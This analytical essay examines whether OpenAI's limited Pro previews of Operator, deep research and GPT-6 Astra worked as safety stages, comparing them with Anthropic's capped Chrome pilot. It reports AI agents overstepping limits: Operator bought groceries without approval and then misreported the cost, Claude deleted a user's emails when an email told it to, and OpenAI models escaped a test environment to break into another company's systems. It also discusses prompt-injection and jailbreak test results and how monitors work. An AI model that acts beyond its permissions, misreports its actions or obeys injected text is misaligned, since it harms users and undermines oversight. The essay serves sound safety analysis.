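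The advantage could be large for deep research, where errors like the ones Ted found look like sound work. It would be smaller for Operator, since anyone can see that the wrong food is in the basket or that an email went to the wrong person. For either product, the advantage depends on subscribers using it in their own field, which OpenAI can't ensure by charging $200.

The other part of the reply is that no stage has to catch everything. Pro subscribers can find the common failures, and OpenAI can look for the rest in other ways. This is reasonable, because finding a failure through real use means letting it happen. For rare failures, the detection formula is close to

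$$1-e^{-np}$$

where $np$ is the expected number of failures in the trial. A 95% chance of seeing a failure requires an expected three failures. In the example about people in distress, the free trial is more informative because it causes an average of two dangerous replies, compared with 0.1 in the Pro trial. A small group of people who are unlikely to be harmed is safer to start with for the same reason that it reveals less.

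Whether that trade is worth making depends on how bad the failure is. Three wrong grocery orders may be an acceptable way to learn about a fault, but a company would do better not to wait for three dangerous replies to people in distress. It can look for that failure with conversations written by clinicians, before anyone vulnerable uses the product. It has to run those tests even if a month passes on Pro without reports of such replies, because the people most at risk were mostly not subscribers.

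A company can also choose early users who are more like the final audience, as OpenAI did with the waitlist for Health and the test of dots on Plus. A small random sample of free users would be even better for finding failures that depend on who is using the product, because it would limit exposure as effectively as a high price without changing the mix of users. But it would include fewer specialists, and OpenAI would have to provide the computing power for free.

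## What the Operator and deep research previews changed

OpenAI's actions between each Pro launch and the wider release are better evidence of a preview's purpose than the company's launch-day announcements. If a preview was a safety stage, those actions should include setting a condition for ending it, publishing something about what went wrong, and making changes that outsiders can trace to Pro subscribers' experience. If OpenAI was mainly rationing or selling access, the wider release should have come when the product became cheaper to run, when OpenAI had more chips, or when a rival offered something similar for less.

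A drop in an agent's error rate would fit either account. A safety stage should lower the rate, but so should ordinary development, because OpenAI replaces its models every few months. A drop would support the safety account only if there were some sign that Pro subscribers contributed to it.

### Operator's safeguards and tests at launch

OpenAI built Operator's safeguards in layers, so that one might catch an error or attack that another missed. They included password entry by users themselves, confirmation requests, refusals and the monitor model. On email and other sensitive sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

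OpenAI tested most of these layers separately before the launch.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks for confirmation when it should | 607 tasks | 92% |
| Model refuses high-risk tasks such as bank transfers | Synthetic tasks, number not published | 94% |
| Model refuses illicit activities | Internal test set, number not published | 97% |
| Model follows injected instructions | 31 scenarios | 23% |
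| Monitor detects an injection attempt | 77 attempts | 99% |
| Monitor flags a harmless screen | 13,704 screens | 0.3% |

Written instructions to the model had cut the rate of followed injections only from 62% to 47%, so more than half of the improvement came from other changes. OpenAI measured the monitor's 99% on 77 attempts from its own red-teaming sessions, so the figure covers only attacks that its testers had already thought of.

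Even the low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance. If a task involves 50 screens and the alarms are independent, the monitor would interrupt about 15% of ordinary tasks at least once. People who see many false warnings may start to dismiss them, and a preview is a good way to find out whether they do.

OpenAI deliberately made the first release too cautious. On its standard test of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, Operator accepted only 55%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Starting strict and loosening later fits the purpose of a safety stage, provided that evidence from use guides the loosening.

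Some of Operator's low risk ratings depended on its poor ability to read screens. It completed only 1% of a set of tasks involving biology tools. In one task, it reached the right web page in all ten attempts but never copied a string of letters correctly. A later model that read screens better would therefore need new tests, even if the preview had gone well.

### Failures during the Operator preview

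The best-known failure became public in February 2025, within weeks of the launch. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. It found some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart, where Fowler had a saved credit card. While he was away from his computer, it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 without asking for his approval. With a tip, delivery and other fees, the order cost $31.43, but Operator afterwards reported a total of $19.68.

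Of the safeguards, only the confirmation request could have stopped this order, and Operator never sent one. Fowler had logged in to the grocery sites himself, as OpenAI intended, but this also gave the agent access to his saved card. Watch mode evidently didn't apply to Instacart, since Operator carried on after he walked away. There was no attacker for the monitor to detect.

OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It said it had already begun introducing stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the agent should ask the user. This is the clearest case of a failure in a Pro preview leading to a promised safety change.

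But OpenAI already knew from its own tests that Operator sometimes failed to ask for confirmation and could get a food order wrong. Fowler's experience added a realistic example of how such an error happens, because he asked the agent to find something and it bought it. OpenAI's reference to ambiguous situations suggests this detail was useful. Fowler was reviewing the product for a national newspaper, so his case is little evidence of how OpenAI responded to ordinary subscribers.

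The same column described a smaller mistake of a kind OpenAI had also seen before. Fowler asked for a cheaper internet plan, and Operator reported one at $13 a month. The plan on the website cost $13 less than his current one, but Operator had missed the minus sign. OpenAI said it was working on Operator's perception. Yash Kumar, who worked on new products at OpenAI, conceded to AARP that Operator "fails miserably at a lot of things".

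Selling access openly did help the safety case by letting outsiders look for security flaws. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* describes how a security researcher paid $200 for a month of Pro and showed that prompt injection could make the agent leak a user's data.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured the risk more systematically. The researchers placed malicious instructions in copies of ordinary websites and counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs. Attacks on Operator succeeded 7.6% of the time, the lowest rate among the agents in their main comparison, while attacks on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 42.9% of the time. But Operator's figure assumed that a user would stop the attack whenever the agent asked for approval or gave a warning. When the researchers assumed that the user never stopped an attack,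 Operator's rate rose to about 31%.

An attentive user therefore blocked about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A company can learn how attentive users are much more easily from a preview than from a laboratory test. OpenAI was well placed to measure this because Operator ran on the company's own computers. OpenAI's later safety reports give figures for how often the model asked for confirmation, but not for how carefully users answered.

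This research probably depended little on the Pro preview. Pro subscribers could use the agent only in OpenAI's own browser, but the team ran it on a simulated desktop computer. That became possible when OpenAI released the agent to developers in March 2025.

### The move to o3

In an addendum to its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) announced on 23 May, 120 days into the Operator preview, that it was replacing Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3. If OpenAI had learned much about safety from Pro subscribers, this was an obvious time to apply those lessons.

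The published safety figures changed only slightly. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%, and followed injected instructions in 20% of the test scenarios, down from 23%. Both changes could be due to chance, since the first represents about a dozen of 607 tasks and the second about one of 31 scenarios. OpenAI did not change the prompt injection monitor, its main defence against such attacks.

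The new model also refused harmless requests less often, with the rate falling from 30% to 13% on a test designed for Operator. On the same test, refusals of illicit tasks rose from 97% to 100%. OpenAI didn't attribute the improvement to anything it had seen during the preview.

One large apparent improvement in the addendum is probably an error. OpenAI scored the new model at 0.97 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and the old Operator at 0.37. In the January card, 0.37 was GPT-4o's score, and Operator's was 0.66. The January test was also harsher, counting only the most effective jailbreaks.

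OpenAI wrote that its training had addressed risks such as prompt injection with "the same datasets and techniques" it had used for the previous model. By this account, four months of use by Pro subscribers had added nothing to that part of the safety training.

The best sign that OpenAI learned from the preview is its statement that Operator now asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in its test. This was the most obvious thing to fix after the incident with Fowler's eggs. But OpenAI didn't mention that incident, and it had published no separate figure for transactions in January, so outsiders can't tell how much the confirmation rate had improved.

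Operator's abilities changed far more than its safety scores. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Operator's score rose from 48.1 to 62.9 on WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, and from 12.3 to 62.2 on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. OpenAI had made wider access depend on both "safety and usability", and by May it could show much more progress on usability than on safety.

The agent remained exclusive to Pro even though OpenAI reported that the new model matched or exceeded the old one on the safety tests specific to Operator. OpenAI didn't say how much further any of the results had to improve before Plus subscribers could use it. The change of model also made earlier experience with Operator a less reliable guide, and the o3 version had been in use for only 55 days when OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July.

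### What OpenAI carried into ChatGPT agent

OpenAI did report one lesson from how people used Operator. It wrote in July that many of the tasks they gave it were better suited to deep research, so it combined the two. That change shaped the product that Plus subscribers eventually received. It made the agent more useful, but combining both sets of tools also gave attackers more ways to attack it.

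According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company kept confirmations, watch mode and automated monitors as safeguards. It restricted the new terminal's internet access and switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker couldn't extract facts from a user's earlier chats. It also added monitors for biological risks. These additions mostly dealt with abilities that Operator didn't have.

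OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent with both versions of Operator on five tests. Higher scores are better on all of them.

| Test | First Operator | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a web page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protects data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protects data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
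| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent beat the o3 version of Operator on only one of the five tests. It did worse on two tests of whether an attacker could steal data, when OpenAI was about to give it access to users' email and files and release it to a much larger audience. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the preview ended because the product had become safe enough.

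The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The first three rows measure only the model's behaviour, without the monitors and filters around it, which may have improved. OpenAI also warned that the confirmation test understated the true rate. Its figures for the two older models are slightly lower than those it had published before, so it had probably changed the test or the scoring. For the most critical actions, such as completing a payment, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation at least 99.9% of the time.

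A reviewer for Understanding AI encountered what seemed to be a new kind of monitor that compared the agent's actions with the user's request. It blocked a grocery store's login page as irrelevant to the request until the reviewer explicitly asked to log in. Such a monitor might have stopped Fowler's order, since he had asked only for a search. But no public evidence links the monitor to his order, and OpenAI had good reason to build it anyway to guard against prompt injection.

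According to OpenAI, several cybersecurity organisations attacked the agent during its development, and their work informed the prompt injection safeguards and tests. The scenarios used in the test in the table's first row also came from red teaming.

Real use did contribute to other tests. OpenAI built one set of conversations to represent how people use its products, and another from adversarial prompts resembling real traffic. It also planned to check queries about biological risks for new jailbreaks after the release. This supports learning from deployment in general, but OpenAI didn't say that any of the material came from Pro subscribers, and a larger audience would have supplied more of it.

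Later research suggests that safety lessons from a browser preview like Operator's may not carry over to an agent with other tools. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against prompt injections in multi-step web tasks. None of the 140 attacks succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 2.6%. But when Saban hid malicious instructions in the add-on skills of coding agents, the same models followed them up to 100% of the time. Saban concluded that developers had hardened their models mainly for the browser, where most earlier attacks occurred.

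Liao and colleagues found a similar weakness when an attack started on a web page and ended on the user's computer. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from the same family as the one Saban tested, carried out the attacker's instructions in 25 of 50 such tasks.

### What OpenAI tested in deep research

Deep research couldn't buy anything, so the main danger from prompt injection was that a malicious web page might make it give a false answer or reveal something private the user had typed. OpenAI trained the model to resist instructions planted in web pages. It also prevented the agent from constructing arbitrary web addresses, because an attacker could otherwise have it send out a stolen password by visiting an address that contained it.

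OpenAI tested five kinds of attack meant to change the agent's answer, such as by making it advertise a website or insert a random location. It compared the model it launched with a research version that lacked the additional safety training. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and sample sizes OpenAI published.

| Attacks | Version without the safety training | Launched version |
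|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 succeeded (1.5–4.0% by type) | 1 of 985 (0–0.5%) |
| With images | 18 of 161 succeeded (5.4–18.5% by type) | 1 of 181 (0–2.6%) |

This is a large improvement, and images were clearly the weaker point initially. The samples for each type were small, with about 200 text attacks and 27 to 39 attacks with images. A type with no successes in 35 attempts could still have a true success rate above 8%. OpenAI also expected real attackers to use more advanced methods than those in its test.

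The table compares two versions of deep research from OpenAI's development process, not the agent before and after its three weeks on Pro. OpenAI described the safer version as the model it launched, and wrote that it had trained the model to resist malicious instructions before Pro subscribers got access. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the preview made the agent safer.

OpenAI didn't say which risks its "further human probing and automated testing" between the two releases covered, or describe the results separately. It did give examples of tests that needed improvement, including a factual accuracy test that counted some correct answers about people as errors because its answer key was outdated.

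The further testing may well have been a campaign on risky advice, such as help with planning an attack. Red teamers wrote conversations in which the models behaved in ways the red teamers considered unsafe, then ranked several models' replies by safety. They rated deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59% of comparisons, but rated o3-mini safer than deep research in about 55%. OpenAI then turned the conversations into an automated test. This combination of human and automated work fits OpenAI's description of the further testing, but the company gave no dates for the campaign, which might have ended before the Pro launch.

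Testers also found the problems whose discovery OpenAI did explain. One external red teamer used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI gave this as an example of the risk of harmful content, and responded by updating its policies and training the model further. On privacy, it promised to strengthen the safeguards as it learned more about how people used the agent. But it did not credit any change in the published card to anything Pro subscribers had done or reported.

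During those weeks, OpenAI added images with citations to deep research's reports and improved the agent's handling of uploaded files, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research*. These changes have little to do with safety, though subscribers may well have asked for them.

### Why access widened when it did

OpenAI forecast that Plus subscribers would wait about a month for deep research, and they waited 23 days. The preview could have ended early because it went well or because OpenAI cut it short in response to competition.

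Kowatek's *OpenAI rolls out deep research to paying ChatGPT users* described OpenAI, Google and Perplexity as racing to get similar tools to more people. A week earlier, Google had opened its version to all subscribers to Gemini Advanced, its paid AI plan. MSPoweruser's *ChatGPT's Deep Research is now launching for $20/month Pro users* reported that critics saw OpenAI's move as a response to xAI's launch of DeepSearch, a free tool.

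This evidence is circumstantial. Before Google acted, OpenAI had already planned to widen access in about a month, so competition can explain at most about a week of the timing. A week would still matter to a company trying to keep its $20 subscribers, who could get a similar tool elsewhere.

The usage limits point more clearly to computing costs. Plus subscribers got 10 queries a month, and Dataconomy (2025) quoted OpenAI's explanation that deep research was "very compute intensive". BGR's *Here's How Often You Can Use Deep Research With ChatGPT Plus* reported that Altman had announced the planned limits before the Plus release date was clear. OpenAI had therefore decided roughly how much computing power to give each subscriber before it finished its additional safety tests.

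On the same day, however, OpenAI raised the Pro limit from 100 queries to 120, which suggests that it wasn't desperately short of chips. Two months later, on 24 April, it raised the Plus limit to 25. These increases are consistent with OpenAI allowing more use as its supply of computing power grew or its costs fell.

On 25 February, OpenAI expanded access from perhaps 125,000 Pro subscribers to more than 15 million paying customers in one step. If it had still been worried about rare failures, it might have started with a tenth of Plus subscribers and watched for a week. The low limit on each account reduced the exposure, but OpenAI had openly said that the limit was due to cost.

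Operator's timing is harder to explain. OpenAI kept it on Pro for almost six months. It cited safety in January and never cited a shortage of chips. By May, Google was selling a bundle of AI tools for nearly $250 a month, which gave OpenAI little reason to make its own agent cheaper. The long wait could reflect caution, a wish to protect Pro sales, or a decision to wait for a better product.

Capacity mattered only at the end, when high demand delayed ChatGPT agent for Plus and Team subscribers. BGR reported that they would get 40 messages a month, a tenth of the Pro allowance. OpenAI had made safety part of its condition for widening access, but it never announced that Operator had met that condition. On the day it widened access, OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent's overall risk was higher.

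### How the predictions fared

o1 pro mode is the simplest case. OpenAI set no safety condition for extending it to Plus, reported no findings from its use, and replaced it after six months with another mode that Plus subscribers couldn't use either. The table compares it with the two agents.

| Prediction | Operator | Deep research | o1 pro mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stage: a stated condition for widening | Yes, but vague, and OpenAI never said it was met | Yes, but only that safety checks continue to meet its standards | No |
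| Safety stage: published findings from use | One, about the tasks people tried | None | None |
| Safety stage: changes traceable to use | The merger with deep research; probably stricter confirmations | None that OpenAI credited to users | None known |
| Rationing or sale: access follows cost and capacity | Only in the last few days | Yes, at least in part | Yes; the costly mode stayed on expensive plans |
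| Rationing or sale: access follows competition | No direct evidence | Plausible for the final week | No evidence |

OpenAI may have learned more from Pro subscribers than it published. It withheld details of the attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid helping future attackers, and it might have kept quiet about faults that subscribers found for the same reason. But it could have published how many purchases Operator made without approval, or how often users rejected a confirmation request, without helping attackers. Outsiders could then have compared 175 days of real use with the 13 errors OpenAI counted in 100 tasks before the launch.

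## Price and vetting as barriers to misuse

The purchase of Fowler's unwanted eggs was an accident. A limited release might also protect the public from deliberate misuse, if it keeps out people who mean harm. That would make a preview safer even if OpenAI learned nothing from it. OpenAI can restrict access by charging $200 a month or by checking who users are. In September 2026, it chose to vet users of the first model it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

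### Whom a $200 price keeps out

Mowshowitz's objection to the deep research launch was that anyone could pay $200, if necessary through another country or on several accounts.

A price mainly deters people who expect to gain little from access. That includes bored teenagers and petty spammers, but also many students and hobbyists who mean no harm. It hardly affects a criminal who expects to make thousands. In its August 2025 threat intelligence report, Anthropic, a rival AI developer, described a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude Code was not part of Anthropic's free plan, so having to pay had not prevented the attacks. A $200 fee would have been 0.04% of a $500,000 ransom.

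Payment records, caps on what one account can do, and OpenAI's ability to close accounts each help a little against misuse. A card payment can link several accounts to one person and give investigators a name. But criminals can use stolen cards, which lead investigators to the card's owner instead, and payment records are useful only once somebody has noticed the misuse.

Caps and closures deter more when each account is expensive. If someone needs $Q$ queries in a month, each account costs $P$, and each account makes $b$ queries before it reaches its cap or OpenAI closes it, the total cost is about

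$$P \times \frac{Q}{b}$$

Under the original deep research cap of 100 queries, 1,000 queries would have cost $2,000. If OpenAI had closed each account after 20 queries, the same 1,000 queries would have required 50 accounts and cost $10,000. On a free plan, they would have cost nothing in fees, however many accounts OpenAI closed. A high price is therefore most useful to a company that detects misuse quickly. It does little to stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer and so pays $200 once.

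OpenAI's June 2025 report on misuse, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a case in which a price might have hindered misuse. A Russian-speaking developer of malware (software meant to damage or spy on computers) signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to improve one part of the code, and then abandoned it. At $200 an account, 30 conversations would have cost $6,000. The developer could have saved money by using fewer accounts, but OpenAI would then have seen more of the project in one place.

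By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks in about 20 months for violating its rules, but it gave no breakdown by subscription plan. Such reports also can't show how many people a price deters, because people who never sign up don't appear in them.

OpenAI's threat model in the GPT-6 Astra system card includes attackers who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. When its monitors flag an account, OpenAI may watch it more closely, restrict it, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban it. The company called this kind of enforcement "a coarse tool". Like usage caps, these measures work on any plan.

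### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

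OpenAI was already under pressure over security. The public had learned in July that other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and judged that its safeguards were strong enough for release. Some of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke through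 an operating system's defences within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI systems for hacking ability, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating therefore rests heavily on its own tests.

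OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating. The first users were organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The table shows the order of access.

| Date | Who got access |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Selected organisations in Daybreak Access |
| 4 September | Pro subscribers and some business customers |
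| By 7 September | All Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers, and developers using the API |

Hall's (2026) *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* reported the day after the launch that Pro customers on the $100 and $200 plans were getting GPT-6 Astra before Plus subscribers. The date when the first Plus subscribers got access is less certain. According to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*, Sottiaux wrote on 4 September that the rollout had reached them too. Plus subscribers therefore waited between one and four days, and Pro subscribers about one day.

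Many Pro subscribers were used to getting new models first and objected to waiting even a day. They filled the replies to OpenAI's launch posts with complaints, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Altman apologised on 4 September and called the rollout "messy". He hoped people could use the model over the weekend but wouldn't promise it. To compensate paying users, OpenAI gave them one reset of their usage limits for each day they went without Astra, counting from 3 September.

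One drawback of selling early access is that it gives a company a reason to keep safety delays short. As these complaints show, subscribers who have paid to be first will treat such a delay as a broken promise, and OpenAI had to compensate them for every day it continued.

More expensive plans still gave broader access. Notebookcheck reported that Plus subscribers could use Astra only in Work and Codex, while Pro subscribers could also use it in ordinary chats, with weekly limits of 50 messages on the $100 plan and 200 on the $200 plan. But buying extra credits did not get anyone access sooner. The order of access on the first day depended first on whether OpenAI had vetted a customer, and then on the customer's plan.

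### What vetting controlled

The vetted organisations got different versions of Astra. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with "a limited set of organizations and full production cyber safeguards", so the first customers apparently had much the same restrictions as the version subscribers got later. A smaller group of "alpha testers" had full access to Astra's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them.

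Defenders need some of the same skills as attackers. For example, a security team may have to write a small program that exploits a flaw to find out whether the flaw is serious. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that AI models were refusing requests from many defenders. OpenAI had just given vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it planned to extend these abilities to more defenders through a level of access called Daybreak Blue.

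Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test requests for exploits of this kind with the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Its completion rate on simulated attacks of the sort security teams carry out with permission rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even so, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, because OpenAI kept blocking activity outside the programme's purpose.

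These figures describe a much stronger barrier than any price. Subscribers can't unlock Daybreak Blue by buying a more expensive plan. Organisations must apply, and individuals must prove their identity and turn on extra account security. OpenAI also restricts access for high-risk organisations and countries. These checks address both parts of Mowshowitz's objection, because someone who must prove their identity can't easily open ten accounts or pretend to be somewhere else.

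OpenAI used the same approach for biology. It gives only vetted organisations access to some research help that could also be useful for making weapons.

Vetting also has weaknesses. OpenAI's threat model includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account and trusted users who exceed their permissions. A stolen Daybreak account is worth far more to a criminal than a stolen Pro account, which is presumably why OpenAI requires the extra security. Vetting also keeps out some honest people, such as self-taught researchers with no employer to vouch for them.

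Vetting doesn't rule out a commercial motive either. Fortune reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. The security companies and infrastructure operators that get the strongest model first include some of the customers OpenAI most wants. But the company doesn't select them only by what they can pay. In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and maintainers of free software to apply for subsidised access. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program might therefore get capabilities that no Pro plan includes.

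OpenAI told Fortune that it would monitor the alpha testers and widen access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". That condition resembles the one it set for Operator in January 2025, and is no easier for outsiders to check.

By 29 September, OpenAI was also offering the Daybreak Blue models inside a product that scans a customer's code for security flaws and prepares fixes. Customers could use the models only within that product, which restricted what they could do with the models as well as who could use them.

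### What OpenAI could learn in a day

One reason to give defenders access first is so they can fix flaws before attackers can find them. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, described the initial restriction to businesses this way. But defenders got the general version of Astra about a day before Pro subscribers, which is rarely enough time to fix a serious flaw and get the fix to everyone who uses the software. The defenders' lasting advantage came from the abilities that OpenAI withheld from subscribers.

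The day between Astra's launch and its release to Pro subscribers was also too short to learn much about the danger that led to its rating. The model needed 41 hours in total to produce its attack on the official version of the browser, so a customer who gave it the same task on launch day would still have been waiting for the result when Pro subscribers got access.

OpenAI could learn some things that quickly, such as whether the service coped with demand and how often the new safety checks interrupted honest work. It had warned that the checks might pause long-running tasks or work unrelated to cybersecurity. Releasing the service to a limited group of businesses could have revealed badly tuned checks within hours. About a week after the launch, in its announcement for business customers, OpenAI described early users optimising computer chips and finding discrepancies in financial statements,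 but it reported no safety lesson from them.

How vetted customers use a model is also unlikely to reveal how other people will misuse it. OpenAI picked these customers because it trusted them, so a day without an attack would have been almost no evidence that the safeguards could stop attackers.

The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning and the release functioned much more like a safety stage. OpenAI's staff used Astra for weeks before the launch, at first under restrictions, and the company based its monitoring of customers on the system it had built for its own employees. It also searched for jailbreaks, using an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the work. These searches found new ways to get Astra to help build exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside firms also looked for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious case.

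Several safeguards then remained in place for every subscriber:

- Training to refuse harmful requests, with a stricter version for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.
- Classifiers that check for dangerous content and can block an answer before the user sees it.
- A separate monitor for cases in which the model itself goes beyond its instructions. It can pause the task, but it runs alongside the model's work, so harm may occur before it reacts.

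The refusals alone would not be enough. In a test of known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber attacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at that rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

The real risk should be much lower, because the test left out the classifiers and other protections. But the calculation shows why OpenAI had to keep monitoring subscribers after the launch and could not rely on a short delay instead.

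One reading of the episode is that OpenAI does not trust price as a barrier to misuse. For its most dangerous model, it put vetted organisations ahead of its highest-paying individual customers, accepted those customers' anger, and withheld the strongest capabilities from them even after they had access. It had not done this for Operator or deep research, which it judged much less dangerous.

On the other reading, the order of access on 3 September made little difference to safety. Pro subscribers got the general model a day later, and all Plus subscribers had it by the end of the weekend or just after. A shortage of chips may explain part of that gap. According to Notebookcheck, a spokesperson described Astra as a very large model and pointed to computing capacity. A week after the launch, OpenAI stopped selling its $200 plan because it was short of capacity.

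Vetting was a serious barrier to using Astra's strongest cyber abilities, but it only briefly delayed access to everything else the model could do.

OpenAI cancelled the release of its next model in this line, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns in internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). The model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI found the problem before any subscriber received the model, as a good pre-release test should allow.

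The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, from its cheaper line of models, and again gave Pro subscribers access first. The delay for Astra had been an exception for a model with unusual risks, and OpenAI returned to ordering access by price once it had a more ordinary model to release.

### Anthropic's capped pilot

Anthropic restricted access differently for a product much like Operator. In August 2025 it began testing Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its AI model, Claude, click, type and fill in forms on a user's behalf. It admitted 1,000 subscribers from a waiting list, which was open only to those on Max, its most expensive individual plan at $100 or $200 a month.

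Anthropic also charged a high price for access to its Chrome pilot, but its cap on the number of users limited exposure far more. OpenAI had perhaps 125,000 Pro subscribers in early 2025, and any of them in the United States could use Operator. Anyone else in the country could get access by subscribing to Pro, whereas a new subscriber to Anthropic's Max plan had no guarantee of getting into the Chrome pilot.

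In its announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic reported testing the agent's resistance to prompt injection with 123 tests covering 29 kinds of attack. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions in invisible form fields, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero.

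A rate of 11.2% is still high, and the cap of 1,000 users was meant to limit how many attacks succeeded. If each user had come across one malicious page like those in the tests, about 112 attacks would have succeeded, compared with 14,000 if there had been 125,000 users. Anthropic also blocked the agent from some types of website, including financial services, and required confirmation for risky actions such as purchases.

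Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, after about three months, and to its other paid plans in December. In November, it reported that a new model and stronger safeguards had reduced the success rate to about 1% for an attacker that adapted its methods, which it said was still a meaningful risk. The two rates come from different tests and aren't strictly comparable, but outsiders could at least see a large improvement before most customers got the product. ChatGPT agent, by contrast, had scored worse than the o3 version of Operator on tests of data theft.

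Like OpenAI's previews, the pilot left unclear how much its users contributed, because both of Anthropic's published rates came from its own attacks on the agent rather than from the 1,000 users. The waiting list could also help sell Max subscriptions, since only Max subscribers had a chance of a place. But each extra subscriber after the first 1,000 brought in revenue without enlarging the pilot, so Anthropic had no reason to make the test group bigger than it wanted for safety. With Operator, by contrast, every new Pro subscriber in the United States enlarged the test group.

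A company can combine these gates, as Anthropic did with price and a cap. The table compares them one at a time.

| Gate | Whom it keeps out | What it can teach | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, as with Operator on Pro | People who can't or won't pay, most of them harmless; few serious criminals | Common failures among heavy users; little about vulnerable people or attacks that need a large audience | A fee from every user, so the company gains by admitting more |
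| Capped waiting list, as with Claude for Chrome | Everyone beyond the cap, whatever their intentions | Common failures, with few people exposed; rare ones mostly stay hidden | Little directly, though it may sell subscriptions if only subscribers can join |
| Vetting, as with Daybreak Blue | People who can't prove their identity or a legitimate need, including some honest researchers; not someone who takes over a trusted account | How specialists use the strongest abilities, and where safeguards obstruct them; little about misuse by strangers | Sales to organisations, minus the cost of checks and subsidies |
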